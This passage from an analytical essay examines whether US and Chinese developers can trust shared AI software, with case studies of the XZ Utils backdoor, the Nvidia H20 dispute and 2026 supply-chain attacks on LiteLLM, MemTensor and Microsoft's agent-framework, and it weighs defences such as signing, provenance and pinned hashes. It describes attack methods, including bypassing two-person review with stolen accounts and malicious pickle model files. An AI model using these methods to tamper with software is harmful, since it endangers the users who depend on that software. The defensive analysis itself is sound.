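Governments may be cooperating even without a treaty. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, described how enemies can arrive at limits without negotiating them. He called this tacit bargaining, in which the parties communicate incompletely or not at all. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) gave the example of poison gas, which the armies of the Second World War largely kept off the battlefield. Each side could recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussion, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, which they had no way to settle.

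Another of his examples is closer to the present case. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, also written in 1960, Schelling (2005) discussed the pause in nuclear testing that the United States and the Soviet Union were then observing without a signed agreement or any right to inspect each other. He still regarded the pause as real arms control, because each side probably abstained only if the other did. He did not think it depended on trust. He accepted that the most easily disguised tests might have continued, but a large explosion was hard to hide. The pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union openly resumed testing and the United States soon followed.

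Shared software lacks most of what made that pause possible. Schelling's condition, that each side can see the other's restraint and respond to it, does not hold between the two governments. Repairs to PyTorch are public, so each country can see the other's contributions, but neither can see when the other has chosen not to exploit a flaw or tamper with a package. An attack may stay hidden for months, and the victim may never learn who was responsible. Repairs also don't depend on what the other side does. If every Chinese company stopped contributing tomorrow, Meta and Nvidia would keep fixing PyTorch because they need it.

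It comes closer to being true of maintainers and the companies they warn. Maintainers can see whether news of a flaw gets out early, and they can leave a company they suspect off the next warning, although a leak is hard to trace when a dozen companies received the same email. *Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion*, a later critical study, objects that Schelling's model of bargaining assumed a shared process for reaching agreements. Maintainers have such a process, with written rules and a person who answers applications, but two intelligence services have nothing comparable for deciding which software to leave alone.

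Schelling did see how one side could begin by itself. If a passenger on a plane remarks that after a crash he would head for the highest hill, his companion knows where to look for him, even if she thought the plan was stupid. A government could likewise announce that it will never tamper with public package registries. That limit would be as simple as "no gas" in war, and the other government could not pretend that it hadn't heard. But the other government would still need a way to check that the promise was being kept.

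## The view that shared code exposes each country to the other

Some people in Washington and Beijing see shared code mainly as a way for the other country to get into their systems. American critics worry that Chinese contributors might hide harmful code in a widely used program. Chinese critics worry that most of the companies controlling the main frameworks, websites and chips are American and have to obey American law.

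### Senator Cotton's letter

*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) compares the resources that machine-learning researchers share to a public well. Developers save a great deal of time and money by using other people's code, models and data, but they have to trust that nobody has poisoned them.

In December 2025 Senator Tom Cotton (2025), the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that this trust had become dangerous. In a letter to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, he wrote that open-source communities assume contributors mean well and that foreign governments have begun to exploit that assumption.

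Senator Cotton's main example was XZ Utils, a compression program in which an unidentified contributor had planted a backdoor. He also mentioned fast-glob, a tool whose only maintainer lives in Russia. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Sen. Cotton urges top White House cyber official to protect open-source software*, the maintainer works for the Russian technology company Yandex, and at least 30 of the Defense Department's ready-made software packages include the tool. Cotton also noted that Alibaba and Huawei rank among the world's top 20 contributors to open-source software.

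None of this shows that a Chinese company has tampered with code. Nobody has publicly established who attacked XZ Utils, and Cotton didn't accuse fast-glob's maintainer of doing anything wrong. The ranking measures how much Alibaba and Huawei contribute, including any work that makes shared software safer. Nextgov/FCW also mentioned research in which Strider Technologies concluded that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea are trying to put backdoors into major public software, but the article gave no example involving a Chinese company.

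Cotton therefore bases his case against Chinese companies on China's national security laws, which he argued can compel them to give technical help to the Communist Party. He cited the Cybersecurity Law, which requires network operators to assist the police and state security agencies. By this argument, the Chinese government could order even an honest engineer at Alibaba to hide something in PyTorch. Cybersecurity Dive added that Chinese companies may have to tell the government about flaws before anyone fixes them, a point that Cotton's letter doesn't make.

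Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, takes the legal argument further in a trade secrets bill he introduced in July 2026. The bill would treat every company based in a designated adversary country as an instrument of that country's government. He said China has "no private companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bill would toughen penalties for trade secret theft* (2026).

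The law gives Chinese officials this power, but that doesn't mean they have used it on open-source code. If Alibaba's engineers submitted a backdoor under their own names and somebody found it, Alibaba would lose foreign customers and probably its seat at the PyTorch Foundation. An official in Beijing could write a similar letter about Google, because American law also lets the government order communications companies to help with foreign-intelligence surveillance. The companies can challenge those orders in court.

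Cotton asked Cairncross to build the government's ability to know where open-source software comes from and to "track contributions from developers in adversary nations", but he did not ask for a ban on Chinese code. Knowing a program's origin is useful to anyone who has to repair it. Tracking developers by country is much harder than tracing the software. Osborne and colleagues struggled to identify even the employers of many PyTorch contributors, and establishing where a person lives or what passport they hold is harder still.

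### Washington's response

Cairncross's office made no immediate comment on the letter. The White House's National Cyber Strategy, published in March 2026, addressed a related problem by calling for companies that run critical infrastructure to remove "adversary vendors and products" from their supply chains, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House's New Cyber Strategy and Executive Order Seek to Deter Adversaries* (2026). That phrase clearly covers a Chinese company selling network equipment, but it's less clear whether it covers an Alibaba engineer who sends PyTorch a free fix.

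In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon not to buy hardware or software "susceptible to adversarial foreign influence" that put its missions at risk. Read broadly, the order could exclude nearly every large open-source project, since nearly all accept work from strangers.

Members of Congress wrote to Cairncross again in May 2026, this time asking him to bring government and industry together to handle the large number of vulnerabilities that AI systems were finding (Office of Representative Latta, 2026). Other lawmakers turned from Chinese programmers to Chinese models. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November, Moolenaar and another committee chairman released the results of a joint investigation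 in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

Washington has been less consistent about helping to maintain open-source software. The Biden administration pledged $11 million to secure it. But a bill on the subject introduced in 2023 failed to advance in the Senate, and in 2025 the Trump administration deleted a passage on the importance of open source from an earlier executive order, as CyberScoop's *Senate Intel chair urges national cyber director to safeguard against open-source software* reported.

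### Chinese warnings about American control

Chinese writers had raised the opposite fear several years before Cotton's letter. In 2019 Zhao Guangli, a reporter for China Science Daily, wrote about it in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. According to a summary by chinapolicy, Zhao warned that American companies had built both dominant AI frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, so the power to lead the technology and set its rules lay outside China.

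Wang Xiaodong argued in *Information Security Research* in 2021 that Google designs its own AI chips and TensorFlow to fit each other, which gives its engineers an advantage that no outside user can match. According to chinapolicy's summary, GitHub also belongs to Microsoft and falls under American jurisdiction, and China has little representation in the Linux Foundation. China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, republished Wang's article, so officials evidently thought the argument worth spreading.

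Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), a group mostly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, updated the list in *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem*. They wrote that most Chinese AI frameworks are built on foreign ones such as PyTorch. Chinese developers also rely on foreign-led projects like NumPy, a Python package for numerical work, and on licences written by American foundations. They concluded that China has no complete chain of its own, from large models down to chip drivers.

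As evidence of danger, Long and colleagues cite GitHub's past restrictions on developers in Iran and Syria, and a bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 to separate American AI from China's. They said the bill would end cooperation in the field if it passed. The GitHub precedent is limited, because the company was complying with American sanctions and in 2021 obtained a licence to restore service in Iran. Long and colleagues also note that people in China can't reach Hugging Face directly, but that barrier is on the Chinese side.

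These warnings differ from Cotton's in that they include no claim that Google or Meta hid anything in the code. Chinese users could be exposed even if an American company published software with nothing hidden in it, because the US government could order the company to stop serving them.

### Watching through a hub and cutting others off

Two US-based political scientists, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, named this kind of power in a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argued that networks such as the internet and the banking system tend to grow unequally because newcomers connect to whatever is already well connected. A few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access (the "chokepoint effect").

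Farrell and Newman's best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service through which banks send one another payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained records from SWIFT to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under pressure from the United States and the European Union, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman added that a government can use a hub on its territory only if it has the laws and agencies to do so.

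The American operators of PyPI, the Python package registry, can learn a little about activity in China. They can see which internet addresses download which packages, and a sudden rise in downloads of certain tools might reveal what a laboratory is working on. But if the engineer in Hangzhou installs PyTorch from a university's mirror, PyPI records only the mirror's request, and the university records hers. Blocking China from PyPI would also have a limited effect. The mirrors would still hold everything they had copied, and because the licences are open, someone in a third country could lawfully pass on most new releases. Chinese users would mainly get new releases later, which matters most when a release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

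A model hub has more information about its users, because many have accounts and must request access to some models. The US government could order Hugging Face to refuse Chinese users, but it would gain little, since China already blocks the site. China also has little leverage as a supplier of models, because Americans would keep the copies of Qwen they already have.

CUDA comes closest to the chokepoint that Farrell and Newman described. Nvidia is the only supplier, and its licence allows it to withdraw CUDA from a country. Installed copies would keep running, but without updates they would gradually fall behind in supporting new chips, and any flaws would remain unfixed. CUDA is less obviously a means of surveillance because it runs on the customer's own machines. To be used that way, it would have to send information out, and a careful customer could look for that traffic or disconnect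 the machines from the internet.

Besides watching a network or cutting off access to it, someone can alter what it carries. A registry's operator could serve an altered package, but a contributor with no authority over the registry could also supply one. This explains much of the difference between the two countries' fears. The United States has legal authority over most of the hubs, so Chinese critics worry about being watched or cut off. China controls few hubs that Americans need, but its engineers and companies produce a growing share of the code and models that Americans use, so American critics worry about tampering.

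### The summons of Nvidia

The Chinese government raised both fears about the American company Nvidia on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. Nvidia had designed this less powerful AI chip to satisfy American export rules. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume selling the chip in China only about two weeks before.

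The regulator said it was suspicious because American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and because American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) repeated both points without naming the experts or describing any test of a chip. According to heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, there was no known confirmation that such technology existed.

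Cotton did introduce a Senate bill in May 2025 that would require export-controlled AI chips to include a way of checking their location, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*. Two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced a companion measure, the Chip Security Act, to detect smuggling. Cotton, who had warned Americans about hidden Chinese code, had thus also given Beijing a reason to distrust American chips. But a proposal to add a function to future chips doesn't show that the H20 already had it, and a location check is different from a remote switch that turns a chip off.

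Nvidia immediately denied the allegation, saying its chips contained no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer answer, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). That answer, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, was aimed at Washington as much as Beijing. Reber argued that any secret control would be a single point of failure, which criminals and hostile governments would try to find. He recalled the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device promoted by the National Security Agency, for which the government would have held spare keys. Researchers found basic flaws in it, and the prospect of government access damaged users' confidence.

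He also rejected comparing a switch built into a chip to the feature that lets people find or erase a lost phone. The phone's owner chooses to turn that feature on, he wrote, whereas the chip's switch would be permanent and beyond the user's control.

Reber's argument shows that Nvidia has a good reason not to build a backdoor, but it doesn't prove that the company hasn't built one. Chinese engineers can't check by reading the code, because much of Nvidia's software is closed. Both Nvidia and Beijing also had commercial reasons for what they said. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s, while Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy fewer foreign chips. Within two weeks of the summons, Chinese authorities had urged firms to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

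The Chinese suspicion may become better founded. A House committee approved a chip security bill in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026), and by July senators planned to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). If the act becomes law, Chinese buyers will know that some American chips can send back information about them, though they will have learned this from a public statute.

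### How an unknown contributor took over XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files. Its library, liblzma, is part of most Linux systems, and Python uses it to read one kind of compressed file. The engineers in San Francisco and Hangzhou therefore very likely both have a copy. For years a Finnish programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils almost alone and without pay.

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change, and later sent more, many of them useful. In the spring of 2022 other accounts, whose owners remain unknown, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin worked too slowly and should hand the project over to somebody else. Collin answered that he had been struggling with his mental health, that the project was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might soon take on a larger role. By the following spring Jia Tan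 was publishing new versions.

In February 2024, more than two years after that first change, Jia Tan added files that looked like ordinary test samples but contained hidden code. The step that activated this code was only in the release package that Jia Tan prepared for Linux distributors, not in the public source code. On some systems, the program that handles remote logins then loaded the altered library, which would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the machine.

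The altered versions reached test editions of Debian, Fedora and a few other Linux systems, but not the stable editions that most companies run. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who had no role in XZ Utils, was measuring the speed of a database on a test edition of Debian when he noticed that logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to liblzma and published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first altered release. Distributors withdrew the altered versions within hours.

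Cotton was right to take the case seriously, because an attacker gained authority over a widely used program by doing good work for two years. The secret key also gives less reason to hope that a country's own use of shared code will discourage its government from tampering with it. Only the holder of the key could have used this backdoor, so a government that planted a similar one could leave it in its own country's computers at fairly little risk.

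### Nationality as a test of trust

The case is much weaker evidence about China. Jia Tan looks like a Chinese name, and most of the contributor's changes were marked with China's time zone. But a few were marked with an Eastern European one, and according to the timestamps, Jia Tan worked through Chinese New Year but not at Christmas. Any programmer can set a computer's clock to another country's time, so these clues could reveal where the attacker lived or could have been planted to mislead.

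A register of contributors from adversary nations would have had to classify Jia Tan by name and commit timestamps, both of which the attacker chose. If reviewers scrutinized Chinese names more closely, the next attacker could use a Canadian one. The register would be most accurate for people who don't hide their identity, such as Ji'an Zhou of Alibaba, who reported a critical flaw in PyTorch under his own name.

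Cotton's legal argument partly holds despite this objection, because a government could pressure an honest contributor who uses their real identity. It is therefore useful to know that one person in Russia controls fast-glob. But Collin lived in Finland, and the attacker exploited his isolation. Requiring a second person to check every release better protects a project against a spy with a false name, an honest engineer under orders and an exhausted maintainer, wherever they live.

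Linux's developers have used a narrower test than nationality. In October 2024 they removed about a dozen Russians from the list of maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, saying the restriction applied to people whose employers were under American sanctions. The Linux Foundation's *了解全球监管和开源*, a guide to these sanctions for Chinese readers, notes that they apply to particular people, organisations and places, and that their drafters never considered open collaboration. An employer is easier to check than a nationality, but the test still misses people who hide or lie about where they work.

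Openness helped Freund, an outsider, catch the backdoor, as defenders of open source also point out, but only after he became suspicious. He first noticed a delay, not a suspicious line, and nobody who read the public source code would have seen the step that activated the backdoor. If Jia Tan's code had run a little faster, it might have reached the stable editions. Once Freund was suspicious, he could take the library apart, compare the release with the public source and show everyone what he had found. A customer who noticed the same half-second delay in CUDA would have had to ask Nvidia to explain it.

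## Whether tampering with software packages can be caught

Senator Cotton wants Washington to track contributors from adversary nations because it is hard to know whom to trust. Checks on the software itself could make trust matter less. If a check catches a malicious release no matter who made it, a company in San Francisco can use code that came through Hangzhou, and vice versa, without deciding whether the people there are honest. Four attacks on AI packages, three of them in the autumn of 2026, show how well such checks work.

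A change to an open-source package goes through several steps before it reaches a user. A programmer proposes it, and a maintainer reviews it and merges it into the public source code. A build machine turns the source into a package, often compiling part of it into machine code. The project's release system, which may sign the package, uploads it to a registry such as PyPI. Mirrors copy it from there, and pip installs it along with its dependencies.

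An attacker can interfere at every step. They can slip harmful code past the reviewers, give the build machine different source code, steal the credentials for signing or uploading, alter a mirror's copy, or trick pip into fetching the wrong package.

### Two accounts, one attacker

Under two-person review, someone other than the author of a change must approve it before the project accepts it. Reviewers catch many honest mistakes and some deliberate tampering, but they see only the source code. In the XZ Utils attack, the step that activated the backdoor was only in the finished release. One person could also use a second account to approve their own change, because a site such as GitHub can't tell whether two accounts belong to different people.

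The attack on LiteLLM in October 2026 exploited this. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface. Companies often run it on a central server that holds their access keys for all those models, so anyone who breaks into the server gets the keys.

In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) traced the attack to May, when their company mistakenly published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. The company removed the file but never cancelled the key. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker then used that token to obtain the tokens of two engineers.

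Review initially stopped the attacker, who could not get the approvals for a change that would make the release system take its code from a different repository. So the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. Releases normally also needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. But the company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish fixes faster, and any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen account and approved it with the other. Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the device rule anyway.

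A project that American and Chinese companies share could require one approval from each side, which would make collusion less likely. The requirement would do little good if a single administrator could still override it.

### A genuine signature on a malicious release

Programmers compare hashes to check whether a file has changed. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file of any length. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" is 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one instruction in PyTorch would likewise produce an unrelated hash. The same file gives the same hash on any computer in either country, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

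A signature links a file's hash to whoever released the file. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the hash. The weak point is the private key, which an attacker can copy.

Sigstore, a free service that the Linux Foundation launched in 2021, lets developers sign software without storing a long-term signing key. The developer or build machine proves its identity through a company such as GitHub or Google, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links that identity to a new key for about ten minutes. The signer uses the key to sign the package and then discards it. Sigstore also records each certificate in a public log from which nobody can delete entries unnoticed. Chinese users who rely on these signatures depend on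 an American non-profit to issue certificates honestly, but they can search the log for false ones.

After an attack in March 2026, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the program. Dholakia wrote in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that users could now verify for themselves that the images came from the company. LiteLLM later acknowledged that in October its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" a malicious version. A customer who checked the signature would have correctly confirmed that the file came from LiteLLM, but would not have learned whether it was safe to run.

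In November the company replaced its stored signing key with Sigstore's short-lived keys. A thief can no longer copy a stored key, but an attacker who controls the same pipeline could again obtain a valid signature. Sigstore's public log would at least preserve some evidence. About 15 minutes after publishing the October release, the attacker deleted the release system's records of what it had run, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

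### Comparing a package with its source

The malicious release did not match LiteLLM's public source code. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) used hashes to compare every file in the release's source archive with the public repository. The archive matched a recent state of the code except for five edited files and a missing folder. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in earlier, legitimate releases. The fifth added one line that made the build system include the missing folder, which held the malicious code. No public version of the source contained that line or folder.

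Singh found this without knowing anything about the attacker. But the four harmless edits show why the comparison is hard to automate. Legitimate packages also differ from their source, so a strict check would have raised false alarms about earlier versions of LiteLLM.

Provenance records make the comparison easier. In each record, the build system lists the source code and instructions it used and the hash of the package it produced, then signs the record. SLSA, a framework that Google proposed in 2021, grades these records by how hard they are to forge. At level 1 a record exists, but the project could have written anything in it. At level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3 the service also isolates each build, so the project's own developers can't access the signing key or change the record.

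A truthful record could have exposed the LiteLLM attack if it had listed the repository that supplied the code. The attacker had pointed LiteLLM's release system at Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm. A program set to accept only code from the real repository would have rejected the package. But LiteLLM had kept its release system in a separate repository since March. A record that listed only that repository would have looked normal, because the attacker used LiteLLM's real release system.

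Reproducible builds let users check a package without trusting the system that built it. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. This takes work from developers, because build tools tend to insert details that change from one build to the next, such as the time. Once a build is reproducible, anyone can rebuild the package and compare its hash with that of the published version.

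Rivals are well suited to checking each other by rebuilding the same package and comparing hashes. Suppose an attacker has one chance in 50 of secretly controlling a company's build machines in a given year. If Meta and Alibaba both rebuilt PyTorch, and users accepted only a package on which the two agreed, the attacker would have to control both companies' machines. The chance of that would be one in 2,500 if the two companies were independent. Two offices of one company would be less independent than Meta and Alibaba, because they would share administrators and passwords and might have to obey the same government. The companies would not need to trust each other or exchange anything except hashes. They would still produce the same bad file if both used the same doctored compiler, or if a malicious change had already got past PyTorch's reviewers.

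### Stolen publishing tokens

An attacker who can upload directly to a registry can skip the review and build steps. Projects have traditionally authorised uploads with a token, a long password that works until somebody cancels it. In September 2026 attackers stole such tokens from MemTensor, which makes software that gives AI agents a memory of earlier conversations.

SafeDep, the security company where Singh works, found that the attackers had added code that made MemTensor's release system hand over its tokens, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026). They then published one malicious version of MemTensor's MemoryOS package on PyPI and three of a plug-in on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. The two plug-in versions in between were clean, so MemTensor may have been publishing fixes while the attackers could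 still publish. It is unclear how long the malicious versions were available or how many people installed them.

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023 to reduce the danger of stolen tokens. A project tells PyPI which release procedure in which repository may upload its packages. For each release, the build service proves that it is running that procedure, and PyPI gives it a token that expires after 15 minutes. With trusted publishing, MemTensor would have had no permanent PyPI token to lose. But attackers who could add code to its repository might have started the approved procedure themselves, unless the procedure required another person's consent. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after March, and the October attacker published through the approved route.

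On 17 November 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a package for building AI agents. They stole passwords and access keys, especially for Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, an analysis for the security company Wiz, Microsoft's repository had no release matching the first malicious version. That version also lacked the source archive and the companion package with the same version number that genuine releases included. The attacker had probably bypassed the approved route and uploaded it straight to PyPI. Five days later, Microsoft had still not explained how, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). The attacker may have used a stolen token. Adopting trusted publishing doesn't protect a project from this if an old token still works.

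The malicious versions were available for about 55 minutes in all. At its usual rate of about 41,000 downloads a week, the package would have had about 220 in that time. The attacker's collection point received at most 50 batches of stolen data. It is unclear who first noticed the attack.

Trusted publishing also makes projects more dependent on companies outside China. It works only with build services that PyPI accepts, which by 2025 were GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState, all American or Canadian. A Chinese project that built its releases on Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, could not use trusted publishing. This defence will not reassure Chinese critics who worry about American control of GitHub.

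### Which file pip installs

In December 2022, somebody attacked PyTorch's users without needing to steal anything from PyTorch. PyTorch's developers publish an experimental "nightly" version on their website. That version needed a package called torchtriton, which was on the website but not on PyPI. The attacker registered the name on PyPI and uploaded a malicious package under it. Pip checked both places and installed the malicious package. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025) cite the case in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* as evidence that the risk to machine-learning software is real.

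The false package copied files from users' computers, including login keys. People who installed PyTorch's nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December were exposed, and PyPI recorded about 2,300 downloads. The PyTorch team learned of the package on 30 December. Someone claimed responsibility, described it as security research and said they had already reported the problem to Meta. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI. Checking PyTorch's own code would not have helped, because nobody had altered it.

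Pinned hashes would have prevented the mix-up. A user can give pip a list of exact package versions and the hash of each file, and pip will reject any file that doesn't match. Few people do this for a nightly version, which changes every day.

The March attack on LiteLLM was possible because its release system always installed the newest version of Trivy, a security scanner, without checking a hash, as JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explained. When attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, LiteLLM ran it. The malicious LiteLLM versions that followed stayed on PyPI for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *security townhall updates*. Users of the company's official Docker image were not affected because the image pinned its dependencies, as LiteLLM's *Security Update* noted. In October, the people at risk were again those who installed LiteLLM without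 specifying a version, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum.

Pinned hashes also let the engineer in Hangzhou use a mirror she doesn't trust, as long as she takes the hashes from PyPI. pip will then reject any file that the mirror's operator has altered. If she takes the hashes from the mirror too, the check won't protect her, because whoever changed a file could have changed its hash to match.

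A pin can also lock in a malicious release. If an automatic updater had pinned LiteLLM 1.107.0 while it was on PyPI, the hash would have confirmed that the user had the malicious file. Some installers can therefore ignore releases younger than a chosen age. Waiting three days would have protected users from the LiteLLM and agent-framework attacks, but it also delays fixes for known flaws by three days.

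| Attack | Defences in place | Would have stopped or exposed it | Would not have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Review of PyTorch's own code | Pinned hashes; reserving the name on PyPI | Review or signing of PyTorch itself |
| MemTensor, September 2026 | Unclear; its release system held permanent tokens | Pinned hashes, for existing users; trusted publishing plus a second person's consent | Trusted publishing alone, if the attackers could start the approved procedure |
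| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Restricted review, approval by two accounts, trusted publishing, signed images | Pinned hashes, for existing users; comparison with the public source | Any of the defences in place |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | A regular release process, which the attacker apparently avoided | Pinned hashes, for existing users; comparison with the public source | Review of the source code |

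LiteLLM had the most defences but also the most downloads of tampered packages. All of its defences were controlled through the same GitHub organisation, so an attacker with the owner's token could disable or get past them. Pinning package versions and comparing packages with their source code are more robust because the user, or any outsider, can do them without the project's help.

### Who raised the alarm

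The LiteLLM release appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported it at 12:06 (The Hacker News), but PyPI did not quarantine it until 13:23. Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000 (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). If the downloads came at a steady rate, about three-quarters came after Machluf's report. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials.

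The delay was partly due to time zones. LiteLLM's staff learned of the attack shortly before six in the morning in California, and the Docker images stayed up for more than an hour longer while the company woke the people who could remove them. It was evening in Hangzhou, so a project with maintainers in both the United States and China would have had someone awake. But giving more people the authority to remove images also gives attackers more accounts to steal.

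MemTensor is a Chinese company, whose research papers give its full name as MemTensor (Shanghai) Technology. Four security companies reported on the attack: SafeDep, the Belgian company Aikido, and the American companies Socket and StepSecurity. PyPI's American operators quarantined the package. Foreigners therefore helped protect a Chinese project and its users, though only partly, since the bad npm versions were still available when The Hacker News published its account.

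This looks more like Keohane's harmony than cooperation, since these companies sell protection against malicious packages. They also had a practical reason not to ignore a Chinese project, because the malware searched infected computers for other projects' publishing tokens and could use them to spread. An attack that began in Shanghai could soon have reached an American package.

### What PyTorch's users can check

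PyTorch's developers have adopted these defences unevenly. A bot merges a change only after one of the project's listed approvers has accepted it. PyPI publishes a hash for every PyTorch file, so users can pin the hashes. In 2025 the project's security policy required a fresh machine for each release build and kept PyPI credentials out of GitHub, so a person had to do the final upload.

That rule would have thwarted the thieves who took MemTensor's tokens, but it prevents trusted publishing, so PyPI can't automatically attach a signed provenance record. The developers also don't promise that outsiders can rebuild the official package bit for bit, so Meta and Alibaba could not yet check each other as described above.

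In 2023 two security researchers, Adnan Khan and John Stawinski, became recognised contributors to PyTorch by getting the project to accept a typo correction. They could then run their own code on some of its build machines and reach credentials that would have let them tamper with releases. They reported the problem to Meta. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz studied security discussions in 50 popular machine-learning projects and found that PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras lagged behind the applications built on them. Discussion is an indirect measure of security, since a team can secure its machines without talking about it in public.

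Users can check much less about Nvidia's closed CUDA libraries. They can use hashes and signatures to confirm that they have the file Nvidia released. The engineers in San Francisco and Hangzhou can also compare hashes with each other to see whether Nvidia gave Chinese customers a different version of a file. Users can watch for unexpected network traffic and compare the libraries' calculations with those of other software.

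But they still can't check the files against Nvidia's source code. Reproducible builds of PyTorch wouldn't change this, because two companies could rebuild PyTorch perfectly and still run it with the same unexamined Nvidia files.

### Sabotage without theft

All four malicious packages stole data and sent it over the internet, which security companies look for. Some of the attackers were probably ordinary criminals. Martin reports that Australian police have charged two men as alleged members of the group linked to LiteLLM's March attack, and Wiz compared the October thieves' conduct to that of criminals who run AI services at their victims' expense. Researchers caught these packages quickly, but that is weak evidence that they would quickly catch an intelligence service that wants to stay hidden for years. Comparing hashes can reveal tampering by either kind of attacker, but somebody has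 to do it, and people usually look because they noticed suspicious behaviour.

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz describe a kind of attack that is harder to notice. In Python, any package that a program loads can change values inside the others. They demonstrated this harmlessly by having one package change PyTorch's value of pi to 3. An attacker could use the same technique to make a model easier to fool or to disable its protections against people trying to extract private data. Such code needs no suspicious network traffic and looks innocent to a reviewer who doesn't understand machine learning. The danger grows with the number of packages a program loads. Hugging Face's Transformers library had 305 direct and indirect dependencies, compared with 14 for requests, a common package for fetching web pages.

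An insider can do similar damage without touching a public package. In 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, said it had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of one of its models. The intern worked there under a real name and did not need to forge a signature or steal a token.

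## Whether tampering with model files can be caught

Unlike ByteDance, most developers download large models instead of training their own. A downloaded file may contain code that attacks the computer that opens it, or the model may have learned harmful behaviour in training. Engineers have good defences against harmful code, though many people don't use them. They have no comparable defence against harmful learned behaviour.

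### Why opening a model can run code

For years most developers saved PyTorch models with pickle, Python's built-in tool for writing an object to a file. A pickle file is a series of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the object. Most are harmless, such as "make a list" or "add this number to it". But some make Python fetch a function by name and run it, because a complicated object may need a special function to rebuild it.

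Whoever writes a pickle file chooses which functions Python runs while the model loads, before the user has typed a question. A function might only arrange numbers into a table, but a malicious file can name one that runs commands on the computer. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PICKLEBALL* that security specialists have publicised the danger since 2011. Researchers have since found pickle models on Hugging Face that stole login details or gave an attacker control of the machine.

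### A file with nothing to run

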